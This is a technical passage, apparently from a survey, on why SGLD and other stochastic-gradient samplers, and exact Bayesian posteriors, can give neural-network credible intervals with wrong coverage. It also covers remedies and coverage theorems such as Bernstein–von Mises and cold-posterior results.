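Keeping the excess variance to 5% therefore takes about 20 passes per draw, whether the user does so with small steps or large batches. For Langevin dynamics with the full gradient, the product of excess variance and passes per draw is exactly 1, so in this model SGLD needs slightly more computation than the method it was meant to speed up. SGLD can, however, give a rough answer in less than one pass.

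### General results for constant steps

The inflated variance also occurs in models other than the Gaussian mean. In *The promises and pitfalls of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, Brosse, Moulines and Durmus (2018) studied SGLD as the dataset grows while the learning rate $\eta$ and the batch size stay fixed. They assume that every observation contributes a convex term to the negative log posterior, with bounded second, third and fourth derivatives, and that the total curvature grows in proportion to $N$. Under these assumptions, the posterior has a single peak.

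Under these assumptions, SGLD's long-run distribution becomes indistinguishable from that of plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the same algorithm without the injected noise. For linear regression with one coefficient, the distance between SGLD's distribution and the posterior provably stays above a positive constant as $N$ grows, even though the posterior shrinks to a point. The same happens when estimating a Gaussian mean. With a learning rate of 0.1 and batches of 100, SGLD's interval for the mean is 1.3 times as wide as the posterior's at 1,000 observations, 2.5 times at 10,000 and 23 times at a million. Plain SGD at 10,000 observations already has 2.3 times the posterior's spread, so the injected noise adds little.

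Their approximation for the long-run variance also shows what drives the error in other models. For a single parameter, let $a$ be the average curvature that one observation contributes at the peak, $s_g^2$ the variance of the individual gradients there, and $s_h^2$ the variance of the individual curvatures. For small $\eta$, the ratio of SGLD's variance to the posterior's is approximately

$$\frac{1 + \dfrac{\eta N s_g^2}{2p}}{1 - \dfrac{\eta}{2}\left(a + \dfrac{s_h^2}{p\,a}\right)}.$$

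Only the numerator contains $N$, through the differences between individual gradients. At the peak, the gradients of the observations cancel over the full data set but not within a batch. In simulated logistic regressions with two coefficients and up to 100,000 observations, Brosse and colleagues found that the variance of full-gradient Langevin draws fell in proportion to $1/N$, while that of SGLD and SGD levelled off.

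Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, also found that SGLD with a constant step generally overestimates the posterior covariance. They replaced the discrete steps with a continuous process, and their result assumes that the batch noise is Gaussian, that its covariance is the same throughout the region the chain visits, that the steps are small enough for the continuous process to be accurate, and that the loss is quadratic around one minimum.

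Neither result tells a user how large the error is for a particular step. Paulin and Whalley (2026), in *Theoretical guarantees for stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics*, gave an explicit bound in October 2026. The negative log posterior must have curvature between two positive constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the batch gradient must be correct on average, and its error must not change too abruptly from one parameter setting to the next. For a step $h$ below a stated limit and $d$ parameters, the bound has two parts:

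$$W_2 \le \frac{E_{\text{step}} + E_{\text{batch}}}{\sqrt{\alpha}}.$$

The part due to finite steps, $E_{\text{step}}$, equals $12\beta h\sqrt{d}$. The part due to the batches, $E_{\text{batch}}$, is the smaller of $\sigma_4^2 h/2$ and $\sigma_2\sqrt{2h}$.

Here $W_2$ is the Wasserstein distance between SGLD's long-run distribution and the posterior, which is roughly how far draws from one must be moved to become draws from the other. $\sigma_2$ and $\sigma_4$ measure the size of the batch error through its second and fourth moments.

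In the Gaussian example with 10,000 observations, the bound at a learning rate of 0.001 is about 0.10 posterior standard deviations if the batch error is Gaussian, and the exact distance is 0.025. At a learning rate of 0.1, the bound is 5.7 and the exact distance is 1.5, so the bound is about four times the exact distance in both cases. Paulin and Whalley also prove that the chain approaches its long-run distribution at an exponential rate, which gives an explicit upper bound on the total error after any number of steps.

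They show by example that the square-root term is necessary. If the batch error is zero except for very rare, enormous spikes, the distance falls only like $\sqrt h$ over a wide range of step sizes $h$. The spikes matter less for a 95% interval than for the distance, because they push only a tiny share of the draws very far out, and the interval leaves out the most extreme 5%.

### Chains that stop too early

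These results describe a chain's long-run distribution, or how fast the chain reaches it on a known kind of landscape. A short run errs in the opposite direction. Suppose SGLD takes steps small enough for its long-run distribution to match the posterior, but stops after only $m$ autocorrelation times. The analyst reports the mean of the draws plus or minus 1.96 times their standard deviation.

The average of the chain misses the posterior mean by a random amount with variance of about $1/m$, in units of the posterior variance. The draws scatter around their own average, and this reduces their expected variance to about $1 - 1/m$. The posterior mean itself differs from the true value with variance 1. The interval is therefore off centre as well as too narrow, and its coverage is approximately

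$$P\left(|Z| < 1.96\sqrt{\frac{1 - 1/m}{1 + 1/m}}\right),$$

where $Z$ is a standard Gaussian variable. For a chain of four autocorrelation times the coverage is about 87%, and for ten it is 92%. The calculation treats the width as fixed, and chance variation in the width lowers the coverage a little further.

In the Gaussian example, at a learning rate of 0.001, four autocorrelation times are 8,000 steps, or 80 passes through the data. The trace of a chain that long would fluctuate plausibly, but its intervals would still miss the true mean at nearly three times the nominal rate.

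The two errors can also cancel. At a learning rate of 0.01, a long chain has about 1.5 times the posterior variance and a coverage of 98.4%. Stopping the chain after six autocorrelation times, or 12 passes, narrows the interval and shifts its centre, which lowers the coverage to 95% under the same approximation. A longer run at the same learning rate would raise the coverage again, so a simulation that finds nominal coverage for one combination of step size and run length does not prove that the chain sampled the posterior.

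Models with many parameters can have both errors at once, because the data determine some combinations of weights sharply and others barely at all. If the model is correct and an observation contributes curvature $a$ in some direction, the batch noise inflates the variance in that direction by a fraction of about $\eta N a/(2p)$, and the autocorrelation time is about $2/(\eta a)$ steps. With the same 10,000 observations, batches of 100 and learning rate of 0.01, the standard deviation of the draws is 23% too large in a direction with $a = 1$. In a direction with $a = 0.001$, one independent draw takes about 2,000 passes through the data, so any realistic run understates the uncertainty.

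### Separated modes

Neural networks pose another problem, which does not depend on curvature, because their posteriors usually have many modes, or separate regions of high probability. Some modes differ only in the order of the hidden units, and missing those does not harm an interval for a prediction. Others correspond to different functions, and a chain that stays in one of them leaves out part of the real uncertainty.

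If the posterior of a predicted quantity consists of two equal Gaussian lumps, each with standard deviation 1, with centres 10 apart, the correct 95% interval is 13.3 wide and spans both. A chain confined to one lump gives an interval 3.9 wide that contains 47.5% of the posterior probability. Convergence checks do not detect the error if every chain starts in the same lump.

The chain would eventually cross from one lump to the other, but this can take an enormous amount of time. Mandt and colleagues note that the time to escape a minimum typically grows exponentially with the height of the barrier around it. Midway between the two lumps, the density is about 134,000 times lower than at the peaks. Doubling the distance between the lumps quadruples the barrier on the log scale, and so multiplies the waiting time by more than $10^{16}$.

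The convex theorems exclude posteriors with several modes by assumption. Their proofs run two copies of the chain with the same noise and show that the copies get closer at every step, wherever they start. That argument fails if the copies start in different valleys, because the gradient pulls them towards different minima. Teh and colleagues' condition does not strictly require a single mode, but their result is a limit theorem, so it does not bound the number of steps before the chain first crosses from one mode to another. They also place high-dimensional posteriors with several modes outside the scope of their analysis.

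Theory does not predict in general whether SGLD intervals for a neural network will be too wide or too narrow. Within one mode, a constant step size and small batches tend to make them too wide. A short chain tends to make them too narrow because it explores too little across modes and along flat directions. This would fit the undercoverage that simulations find for a fully connected network. The net effect depends on the step size, the run length and the network.

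### Removing the batch noise

The most direct remedy for scattered draws is a less noisy gradient. The method that Brosse and colleagues analyse, SGLD Fixed Point or SGLDFP, uses control variates, which are quantities with a known average that one subtracts to reduce random error. The user first finds the peak of the posterior, $\theta^*$, by ordinary training. With $U_i$ denoting observation $i$'s term in the negative log posterior, the batch estimate of the gradient then becomes

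$$\nabla U_0(\theta) - \nabla U_0(\theta^*) + \frac{N}{p}\sum_{i \in S}\big[\nabla U_i(\theta) - \nabla U_i(\theta^*)\big],$$

where $U_0$ is the prior's term and $S$ the batch. The full gradient is zero at the peak, so the subtraction leaves the estimate correct on average. If $\theta$ is close to $\theta^*$, each bracket is small and so is the noise.

In the Gaussian mean model, the bracket equals $\theta - \theta^*$ for every observation, so the batch noise vanishes. At a learning rate of 0.1, the interval is 1.03 times the correct width, compared with 2.5 times for SGLD, and an independent draw still takes only a fifth of a pass through the data. In other models, some noise remains because the curvature differs between observations. On a dataset of forest cover types, Brosse and colleagues found that the variance of the gradient grew in proportion to $N$ with control variates and to $N^2$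 without them.

*The promises and pitfalls of stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics* proves that the distance between SGLDFP's distribution and the posterior shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$ as the dataset size $N$ grows. This is weak evidence about intervals, because the posterior's own width shrinks at the same rate, and a sampler that always returned the posterior mode $\theta^*$ would satisfy a bound of the same order. The paper's expansion of the variance is more informative. It shows that the relative error depends on the learning rate $\eta$ but not on $N$, so one small learning rate works for datasets of any size.

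Control variates depend on $\theta^*$, which is a weakness for neural networks. Once the chain moves far from the peak, the gradients there have little to do with those at the peak, and subtracting the peak gradients can add noise. With a step tiny enough to keep the chain close, it may not move at all. *Tuning Stochastic Gradient Algorithms for Statistical Inference via Large-Sample Asymptotics* (Negrea, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier comparison on a matrix factorisation problem in which an automatic criterion selected a step of $10^{-10}$. The chains with control variates started at the peak and essentially stayed there, so they carried no information about uncertainty, although their predictive errors looked excellent.

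Without control variates, users can still control the accuracy by shrinking the step or enlarging the batch. Brosse and colleagues show that if the step is proportional to $N^{-\beta}$ and the batch size to $N^{\alpha}$, any combination with $\alpha + \beta = 2$ gives a fixed accuracy with computation proportional to $N$. A fixed batch size therefore needs a step proportional to $1/N^2$, and the usual step of $\eta/N$ needs a batch that is a fixed fraction of the dataset.

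### Counting the batch noise as part of the sampler

Batch noise does no damage if the user accounts for it. In the Gaussian example, one can multiply the variance of the injected noise by

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\eta}{2} - \frac{\eta N}{2p},$$

and the long-run variance is then exactly $1/N$. At a learning rate of 0.01, this means injecting about half the usual noise variance. The interval is correct, and an independent draw costs two passes through the data. At a learning rate of about 0.02, $\kappa$ reaches zero. The batches then supply all the noise, and plain SGD gives one independent draw from the posterior per pass. Mandt and colleagues derived a similar rule for tuning SGD as an approximate sampler.

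Matching the posterior is harder in more than one dimension, where the batch noise has to match it in shape as well as size. A single learning rate can't do this, so Negrea and colleagues multiply the gradient and the injected noise by preconditioning matrices. They prove that, as the dataset grows, the suitably rescaled path of the chain near a peak converges to an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, a random walk with a steady pull towards the centre. One can calculate the covariance of this process and set it equal to the posterior's.

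The theorem assumes that the likelihood is smooth, that its derivatives have enough finite moments, that its peak converges to a fixed point as $N$ grows, and that the estimates of curvature and gradient variance converge in a neighbourhood of that point. It does not require convexity. Extending the result to the chain's long-run distribution also requires that the likelihood curve downwards in every direction and that no probability escape to infinity.

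The theory's predictions agree well with the results in the three regression-type problems that Negrea and colleagues tried. Preconditioned SGLD took 2.2, 2.3 and 3.0 passes per independent draw, where the theory predicts 2. In a logistic regression on a million airline records, SGD took 150 passes without preconditioning and about one with it. The theory correctly predicted that the run without preconditioning would be slow, but its figure of 480 passes was about three times too high. Negrea and colleagues call the mixing-time predictions heuristic, because convergence of the path does not prove convergence of the mixing time.

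The theorem is of limited use for networks because it keeps the number of parameters fixed as the data grow and describes only one peak. The rescaling symmetry of ReLU units also leaves directions in which the likelihood is perfectly flat. The full preconditioner would be unmanageable in any case, with about 69 billion entries for the 262,144 weights between the two hidden layers of Villarraga and Daziano's larger network.

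The theorem also covers misspecified models, but the user then has to choose which distribution to target. The curvature of the assumed likelihood pulls the sampler towards the centre, while the batch noise reflects the actual variability of the data. When these don't match, one tuning reproduces the posterior and another reproduces the sampling variability of the estimate. Negrea and colleagues give settings for both targets and for mixtures of them.

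### Accepting and rejecting on a batch

The exact Langevin sampler, which includes the accept/reject test that SGLD omits, is called the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA). Its test compares losses over the full dataset, so it loses the computational savings of using batches. One shortcut is to compute the loss on a batch, and Bieringer, Kasieczka and colleagues (2023), in *The surrogate Gibbs-posterior of a corrected stochastic MALA*, worked out how this changes the distribution of the draws.

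Their algorithm includes each observation in the batch with probability $\rho$. It then proposes a move and accepts or rejects it by comparing the loss on the new batch with the stored loss from the previous one. The chain still has a well-defined target, but that target is no longer the posterior. In the exact posterior, observation $i$ with squared error $\ell_i$ contributes the factor $e^{-\lambda \ell_i/N}$, where $\lambda$ is an inverse temperature that equals $N/(2\sigma^2)$ in the ordinary Bayesian case with Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$. Under the batch test, the factor becomes

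$$\rho\, e^{-\lambda \ell_i/(N\rho)} + 1 - \rho.$$

Bieringer and colleagues call the resulting distribution a surrogate posterior. Each observation's factor is at least $1-\rho$, so when $\rho$ is small, an observation can barely lower the density of a parameter setting that fits it badly.

They fix part of the problem. A batch with few observations has a low total loss, so the uncorrected test favours small batches. Adding $\log\rho$ to the scaled loss for each included observation offsets this and changes the factor to $e^{-\lambda\ell_i/N} + 1 - \rho$. The next table gives the weight of one observation, relative to a perfect fit, when $\rho = 0.1$ and the noise variance is 1.

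| Distance between the observation and the prediction | Exact posterior | Batch test | Corrected batch test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.90 | 0.54 |

The corrected target is much closer to the posterior but still flatter than it. For a Gaussian mean with a large dataset, the curvature of these targets at their peak implies intervals almost six times as wide as they should be for the plain batch test and about twice as wide for the corrected one.

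Bieringer and colleagues prove that the corrected target is close to a posterior with inverse temperature $\lambda/(2-\rho)$ if the functions are bounded and the prior is uniform on a box. This higher temperature alone widens intervals by up to 41%. Their bound on the remaining discrepancy, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, is proportional to $\lambda^2/N$. The bound is therefore small only if $\lambda$ is well below $\sqrt N$, whereas the ordinary Bayesian value of $\lambda$ grows in proportion to $N$.

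The correction is therefore better suited to finding accurate functions quickly than to reproducing the posterior's spread, and the coverage theorem for sets drawn from the corrected target applies to that target, not to the ordinary posterior. In practice, the correction has an adjustable weight. How fast the algorithm converges for a general weight is an open question.

### Samplers from 2026

Mensch, Holdijk and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Stochastic Gradient Posterior Sampling with Lattice Based Discretisation*, remove part of the batch noise by changing the form of the step. At each update, every parameter moves up or down by exactly $\sqrt{2\gamma}$. The batch gradient only sets the odds: the probability of moving up is

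$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{\gamma}{2}}\;\hat g,$$

where $\hat g$ is the batch estimate of the gradient of the negative log posterior. A wild gradient can make a move in one direction certain but cannot make it longer. The squared size of each parameter's move is thus always $2\gamma$, and the batch noise affects only the correlations between the moves of different parameters.

For the Gaussian mean, this removes the bias. The average move is the same as SGLD's and the squared size of each move is fixed, so the long-run variance is exactly $1/N$ for any batch size. This result requires the formula to give a probability between 0 and 1. With 10,000 observations and batches of 100, it practically always does at a learning rate of 0.001, but it fails to in about 16% of steps at 0.01 and about two thirds of steps at 0.1. Mensch and colleagues clip the value in those steps and acknowledge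 that clipping can introduce a bias. The exact result therefore holds mainly where ordinary SGLD is already close to correct.

Their theorem bounds the mean squared error of chain averages of suitably smooth quantities, and the upper bound for the lattice method is never larger than the one for SGLD. A smaller upper bound does not guarantee a smaller error, so the experiments matter. In a linear regression with 1,000 observations, 20 coefficients and a known posterior, they measured the divergence between the draws and the posterior. Perfect sampling would give about 0.055. With batches of 32 and the larger of two initial step sizes, the divergence was 2.44 for SGLD and 0.73 for the lattice method. With the smaller step size, it was 0.087 and 0.064, respectively.

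The lattice method's advantage was less consistent in a logistic regression on 569 breast cancer cases. With one or two observations per batch and the largest step, SGLD failed completely while the lattice method stayed stable. But at an intermediate step with batches of 8 or more, SGLD came closer to the reference posterior than the lattice method did. These problems have at most 31 parameters and posteriors with a single peak, so they test how the samplers respond to batch noise, not whether they can find separate modes.

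Microcanonical Langevin dynamics gives the parameters a velocity of fixed length, and the gradient changes only its direction. The version that Sommer and colleagues adapted to batches in 2026 uses the batch noise in place of injected noise. As with plain SGD in the Gaussian example, its draws therefore have the posterior's spread only if the step size suits the size of the noise. With many parameters, the noise must also have a suitable shape.

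## Theory of the posterior: when exact Bayesian intervals reach their stated coverage

A sampler with no batch noise, discretisation error or slow mixing would give exact credible intervals. These could still contain the true value less often than stated, because coverage also depends on the prior, the likelihood and the network. For small models with plenty of data, the Bernstein–von Mises theorem guarantees nominal coverage. The theorem does not apply to neural networks, and the results that replace it are limited to special priors, averages of the function, or intervals much wider than those practitioners report.

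### The Bernstein–von Mises theorem

Let $\theta_0$ be the true parameter, $\hat\theta$ the maximum likelihood estimate (the value that makes the data most probable), and $I(\theta_0)$ the Fisher information, which is the average curvature that one observation adds to the negative log likelihood at the truth. The theorem, as *Hidden Axis of Uncertainty* (2026) states it, is that

$$\left\| p(\theta \mid D) - N\!\left(\hat\theta,\ \tfrac{1}{n} I(\theta_0)^{-1}\right) \right\|_{TV} \to 0$$

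as the number of observations $n$ grows. The total variation distance on the left is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any one event. The posterior thus turns into a Gaussian around the maximum likelihood estimate, whatever the prior.

Over repeated samples, $\hat\theta$ scatters around $\theta_0$ with covariance $I(\theta_0)^{-1}/n$, the same covariance that the posterior has around $\hat\theta$. The credible interval therefore has the same centre and width as the usual confidence interval, and so the same coverage. In the coin example, 35 heads in 100 tosses gave a credible interval from 0.27 to 0.45, and the standard confidence interval runs from 0.26 to 0.44. With 3,500 heads in 10,000 tosses, the two intervals agree to within 0.0001.

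*Theoretical guarantees for neural estimators in parametric statistics* (2025) cites Aad van der Vaart's textbook version of the theorem, which requires the probability of the data to change smoothly with the parameter and the Fisher information matrix to be invertible. The prior must also have positive density in the neighbourhood of $\theta_0$, the data must be able to distinguish $\theta_0$ from every other value, and the number of parameters must stay fixed as $n$ grows. *Exploration via Epistemic Value Estimation* (2023) goes through a similar list of conditions and concludes that neural networks cannot meet them all.

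Networks have no unique true parameter, because reordering the hidden units leaves the function unchanged. Their information matrix is not invertible either. The two-weight network with output $abx$ and noise of variance 1 has the information matrix

$$I(a,b) = E[x^2]\begin{pmatrix} b^2 & ab \\ ab & a^2 \end{pmatrix},$$

whose determinant is zero for every $a$ and $b$. The data cannot distinguish $(a, b)$ from $(2a, b/2)$, so no amount of data turns the posterior for the two weights into a narrow Gaussian.

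These two failures do not by themselves invalidate an interval for a prediction. The small network's output depends only on the slope $c = ab$, which the data determine, and the theorem holds for $c$ as long as the true slope is not zero. The theorem's assumption of a fixed number of parameters is harder to drop. Melev and Kauermann (2025), in *Position: There Is No Free Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification*, point out that modern machine learning has at best about as much data as parameters, and usually far less, so the prior keeps its influence. *Online Bernstein-von Mises theorem* (2025), which treats data that arrive in batches, has a final bound that requires a sample size well above the cube of the number of parameters. For the pbnn example, with 2,701 parameters and 100 observations, the cube is about 20 billion. Such conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so intervals may still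 reach their stated coverage without them, but the classical theory does not guarantee it.

### When the likelihood is wrong

The Bernstein–von Mises theorem extends to misspecified models, in which no parameter setting reproduces the process that made the data. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) credits this extension to Bas Kleijn and van der Vaart. The posterior still becomes Gaussian and concentrates, but around the parameter $\theta^*$ whose predictions are closest to the true process in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. According to *A deterministic and computable Bernstein-von Mises theorem* (2019), credible intervals are also confidence intervals only if the model is correct.

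The reason is that two matrices that coincide in a correct model come apart. Let $J$ be the average curvature of one observation's negative log likelihood at $\theta^*$, and let $V$ be the covariance of one observation's gradient there. The two covariances are

$$\text{posterior:}\ \ \tfrac{1}{n}J^{-1}, \qquad\qquad \text{estimate over repeated datasets:}\ \ \tfrac{1}{n}J^{-1} V J^{-1}.$$

Statisticians call the second expression the sandwich, because $V$ lies between two copies of $J^{-1}$. If the model is correct, $V = J$ and the sandwich reduces to $J^{-1}$.

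Suppose an analyst estimates a mean from Gaussian data and assumes a variance of 1, but the true variance is 4. Then $J = 1$ under the assumed model and $V = 4$ under the true distribution. The posterior has variance $1/n$ and the sample mean has variance $4/n$, so the 95% interval extends only 0.98 true standard errors on either side of its centre and covers the mean about 67% of the time. More data do not improve the coverage, because both variances shrink at the same rate.

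In applied work, ignoring dependence between observations can also reduce coverage. Suppose each traveller in a survey answers ten questions, and the errors in one person's answers have a correlation of 0.3. The variance of an average is then 3.7 times what a model with independent answers implies, and that model's 95% interval covers the true value about 69% of the time.

A wrong mean function is worse than a wrong noise level. If the truth is $x^2$ on the interval from −1 to 1, with inputs spread evenly, the best-fitting straight line is flat at 1/3. As data accumulate, the interval for the function at $x = 0$ shrinks around 1/3 and eventually excludes the true value, 0. The sandwich covariance would give a correct interval for the height of that line, but not for the true function. A flexible network largely avoids a wrong mean function, but its likelihood can still misstate the noise.

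### Temperature

Sampling at temperature $T$ raises the posterior density to the power $1/T$. For a Gaussian mean with a flat prior, this multiplies the posterior variance by $T$. The centre does not move, so the coverage of a 95% interval in a correct model is $P(|Z| < 1.96\sqrt{T})$, where $Z$ is a standard Gaussian variable. *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for sparse generalized linear models* (2026) obtains the same multiplier for regression models with a small number of relevant coefficients. The last column of the table gives the coverage, by the same calculation, when the analyst assumes a variance of 1 but the true variance is 4.

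| Temperature | Coverage, correct variance | Coverage, true variance 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 99.99% | 95% |
| 1 | 95% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 83% | 51% |
| 0.1 | 46% | 24% |
| 0.01 | 16% | 8% |

A temperature of 0.1 has the same effect as counting every observation ten times. Low temperatures still became popular for neural networks. In *How Good Is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (2020), Wenzel and colleagues reported that image and text classifiers predicted new data better at temperatures well below 1 than at 1, the temperature of the Bayesian posterior. Researchers called this the cold posterior effect.

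Later work has mostly looked to the likelihood to explain the cold posterior effect. In 2021, Izmailov and colleagues, using the full-batch sampler described earlier, found little sign of the effect once they switched off data augmentation, which trains the network on randomly altered copies of the images. Laurence Aitchison pointed to the labels. Standard image collections keep pictures on which human labellers agree, so the labels are less noisy than the usual likelihood assumes. In the Gaussian example, this corresponds to assuming a variance of 1 when the true variance is 0.1, and a temperature of 0.1 then restores 95% coverage exactly. Melev and Kauermann suggest that Peter Grünwald's "safe Bayesian" approach, which reweights the likelihood when the model is wrong, could justify cold posteriors. However, Grünwald designed it to give the data less weight, which means a temperature above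 1, so it fits poorly with cold posteriors, whose temperature is below 1.

The cold posterior effect concerns prediction scores. According to *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks*, papers on Bayesian deep learning judge their posteriors almost entirely by such scores. Scores on held-out labels depend heavily on the posterior's centre. Cooling can improve the centre while making the interval for the underlying function far too narrow, so an analyst who wants intervals cannot choose the temperature by predictive accuracy.

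### Intervals for whole functions

A network stands in for an unknown function, and a function has infinitely many degrees of freedom. The best-understood case is a model in which the answer has a formula. Knapik, van der Vaart and van Zanten (2011), in *Bayesian inverse problems with Gaussian priors*, write the unknown function as a sum of waves of rising frequency with coefficients $\mu_1, \mu_2, \dots$. In the simplest version, the data give each coefficient with an independent error of variance $1/n$, and the prior is

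$$\mu_i \sim N(0,\ i^{-1-2\alpha}).$$

A larger $\alpha$ makes the high-frequency coefficients smaller and the functions smoother. The true function has smoothness $\beta$, which means that $\sum_i \mu_i^2 i^{2\beta}$ is finite.

The posterior mean keeps the low frequencies almost unchanged and shrinks the high ones almost to zero, with the transition at about wave number $n^{1/(1+2\alpha)}$. With 1,000 observations, a prior with $\alpha = 1$ keeps about ten waves and one with $\alpha = 2$ about four. If the true function has substantial components between the fourth and the tenth wave, the smoother prior removes them from the estimate. It also leaves them almost no posterior variance, because it gives large values there very little probability. The resulting interval is centred in the wrong place, and its width does not reflect the error.

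The bias can be as large as order $n^{-\beta/(1+2\alpha)}$, while the posterior spread is of order $n^{-\alpha/(1+2\alpha)}$. Their ratio grows like

$$n^{(\alpha-\beta)/(1+2\alpha)}$$

when $\alpha > \beta$. With $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, this is about 4 at 1,000 observations and 16 at a million. For a single 95% interval with an otherwise correct width, a bias of one standard deviation lowers the coverage to 83%, two lower it to 48%, and four to 2%. More data make the problem worse, the opposite of what happens in the Bernstein–von Mises setting.

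A 95% credible ball is centered at the posterior mean, with its radius chosen so that it holds 95% of the posterior. Knapik and colleagues prove that if the prior is too smooth, the ball's coverage tends to zero for some true functions. If the prior is rougher than the truth, the coverage tends to 100%. If the prior matches the truth, coverage is full for each fixed function but lower along sequences of functions that get harder to estimate as $n$ grows. Dennis Cox concluded in 1993 that credible sets have zero coverage in this kind of model, but Knapik and colleagues argue that this is true only of priors that are too smooth.

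The 100% coverage has a geometric explanation. In high dimensions, nearly all posterior draws lie at almost the same distance from the posterior mean, so a 95% ball has almost the same radius as a 50% ball. The distance from the posterior mean to the truth is also nearly constant across datasets, but it is smaller than that radius. The ball is therefore too cautious, though its radius is of the right order.

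Applied researchers seldom report balls, so the results for single numbers matter more. For rough quantities, such as the function's value at one point, intervals have coverage between 95% and 100% if the prior is rough enough, which here means rougher than before, with $\alpha$ below $\beta - 1/2$. A prior that is too smooth again gives zero coverage for some functions. The same cut-off applies to quantities that depend even more on high frequencies, such as slopes.

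If a quantity, such as an average, depends little on the high frequencies of the unknown function, a Bernstein–von Mises theorem holds and 95% intervals have 95% coverage, provided the prior is not much smoother than the truth. An average slope over a population can also meet this condition, because integration by parts turns it into a weighted average of function values if the density of the inputs is smooth and falls to zero at the edges. An interval for an average marginal effect is therefore more likely to reach its stated coverage than an interval for one traveller's marginal effect.

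There are two standard remedies for the bias. The first is to undersmooth, choosing a prior slightly rougher than the best one for estimation, so that the spread outgrows the bias. *Discussion of "Frequentist coverage of adaptive nonparametric Bayesian credible sets"* (2015) credits Knapik and colleagues with making clear that this works, and adds that the mismatch also disappears if the credible level rises towards 100% as the data grow. The second is to multiply the interval's radius by a factor that increases slowly with $n$, such as $\log n$. If the bias is four standard deviations, tripling the width of a 95% interval raises its coverage from 2% to 97%. Inflation by a logarithm works only if the bias exceeds the spread by no more than a logarithmic factor, so it eventually fails when the ratio of bias to spread grows like $n^{1/5}$.

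### Coverage theorems for neural networks

Franssen and Szabó (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification for nonparametric regression using Empirical Bayesian neural networks*, simplify the problem by treating only the last layer as Bayesian. They split the data in two and train a deep ReLU network on the first part. They then discard its output weights, keep the $k$ functions computed by the last hidden layer, and use the second part of the data to compute a posterior for new output weights on those functions. With a Gaussian prior, this posterior has a formula, so no sampler is needed.

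*Hidden Axis of Uncertainty* points out that the Bernstein–von Mises theorem assumes a model chosen in advance, whereas most networks with Bayesian output layers learn their features from the same data that update the output weights. Splitting the data deals with this difficulty.

Franssen and Szabó prove that a credible ball contains the true function with probability as close to 1 as desired if its radius is multiplied by a constant times $\log^3 n$. They assume that the smoothness and the noise variance are known, that the trained network is sparse and close to the best possible fit, and that the $k$ functions are nearly orthogonal. Without the last assumption, one could add a final hidden layer with a single unit to any network whose output is non-negative. The output would not change, but the last-layer posterior would have only one weight to vary, and the ball would be far too small.

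The factor is large, since $\log^3 n$ is about 330 at 1,000 observations and about 1,270 at 50,000, even before multiplying by the unspecified constant. It is there because the accuracy of the first-stage network is known only up to logarithmic factors. Some inflation still seems unavoidable, since the uninflated balls never contained the truth in the simulations that accompany the theorem.

Bieringer and colleagues (*Journal of Machine Learning Research*, 2026) treat all the weights as Bayesian, with a uniform prior on a box. Their theorem applies to both the exact posterior and the corrected batch sampler from the previous section. They describe coverage for Bayesian networks as a longstanding open problem. The obstacle is that nearby functions can have very different weights, even though nearby weights give nearby functions.

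They avoid this problem by measuring the radius in the space of weights. For a network with one hidden layer and weights between $-B$ and $B$, they fix a centre $\vartheta_0$ without looking at the data and find the smallest $\tau$ such that 95% of the posterior draws lie within $\tau/B$ of it, where distance is the sum of the absolute differences between the weights. They then place a ball of radius $\tau \log n$ in function space around the posterior mean, and prove that this ball contains the true function with probability at least 95% for large $n$. The width of the network has to grow like $n^{d/(2\beta+d)}$, where $d$ is the number of inputs.

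The same proposition shows that the ordinary credible ball, with its radius measured in function space, shrinks at the best possible rate. However, the proposition does not guarantee coverage for this ball, and it gives no bound on the size of the other ball, whose coverage it does guarantee.

The symmetry of the hidden units suggests how large the guaranteed ball can be. Reversing the order of the units turns a posterior draw into another point with equal posterior density. If a ball around $\vartheta_0$ holds 95% of the draws, it must hold both the draw and its reversed copy for at least 90% of draws, so its radius is at least half the distance between the two. Suppose there are 1,000 observations, one input and ten hidden units, which matches the required width for $\beta = 1$, and $B = 1$. If the draws spread over the box about as widely as the prior does, the reversal moves 30 weights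 by an average of 2/3 each, a total distance of 20. The radius in weight space is then at least 10, and multiplying by $\log n$ gives about 69. If all the candidate functions lie between −1 and 1, no two of them can be more than 2 apart, so the ball contains every function that the model can express. In such a case the theorem is correct but does not narrow down which functions are plausible.

The theorem is also conservative in how much it lets the data count. In the posterior of Bieringer and colleagues, the inverse temperature $\lambda$ sets the weight of the squared errors. Their explicit admissible value is

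$$\lambda = \frac{n}{8\sigma(\sigma + C_f) + 128(\sigma^2 + C_f^2) + 32\,C_f \max(2C_f, C_\varepsilon)},$$

where $C_f$ bounds the functions and $\sigma$ and $C_\varepsilon$ describe the size of the noise. With $C_f = 1$ and a noise scale of 0.1, the denominator is $0.9 + 129.3 + 64$, so $\lambda$ is about $n/194$. The correct Gaussian likelihood corresponds to $\lambda = n/(2\sigma^2) = 50n$, which is about 9,700 times larger.

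Where the posterior is roughly Gaussian, its standard deviation is about 100 times too large. The method effectively runs at a temperature of 9,700, so 1,000 observations count as much as a tenth of one observation. The coverage theorem requires $\lambda$ to be smaller still, by at least a factor of two. Intervals computed with these values would almost always contain the true value, but they would rarely exclude any other value either.

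Two lines of work on sparse networks, in which most weights are zero or nearly so, avoid inflation. *Uncertainty Quantification for Sparse Deep Learning* (Wang and Ročková, 2020) uses a spike-and-slab prior, which gives each weight below the top layer some probability of being exactly zero. It proves Bernstein–von Mises theorems for the function's average over the observed inputs and for the average of its square. The true function need not be a network, only smooth enough, because sparse networks approximate smooth functions quickly.

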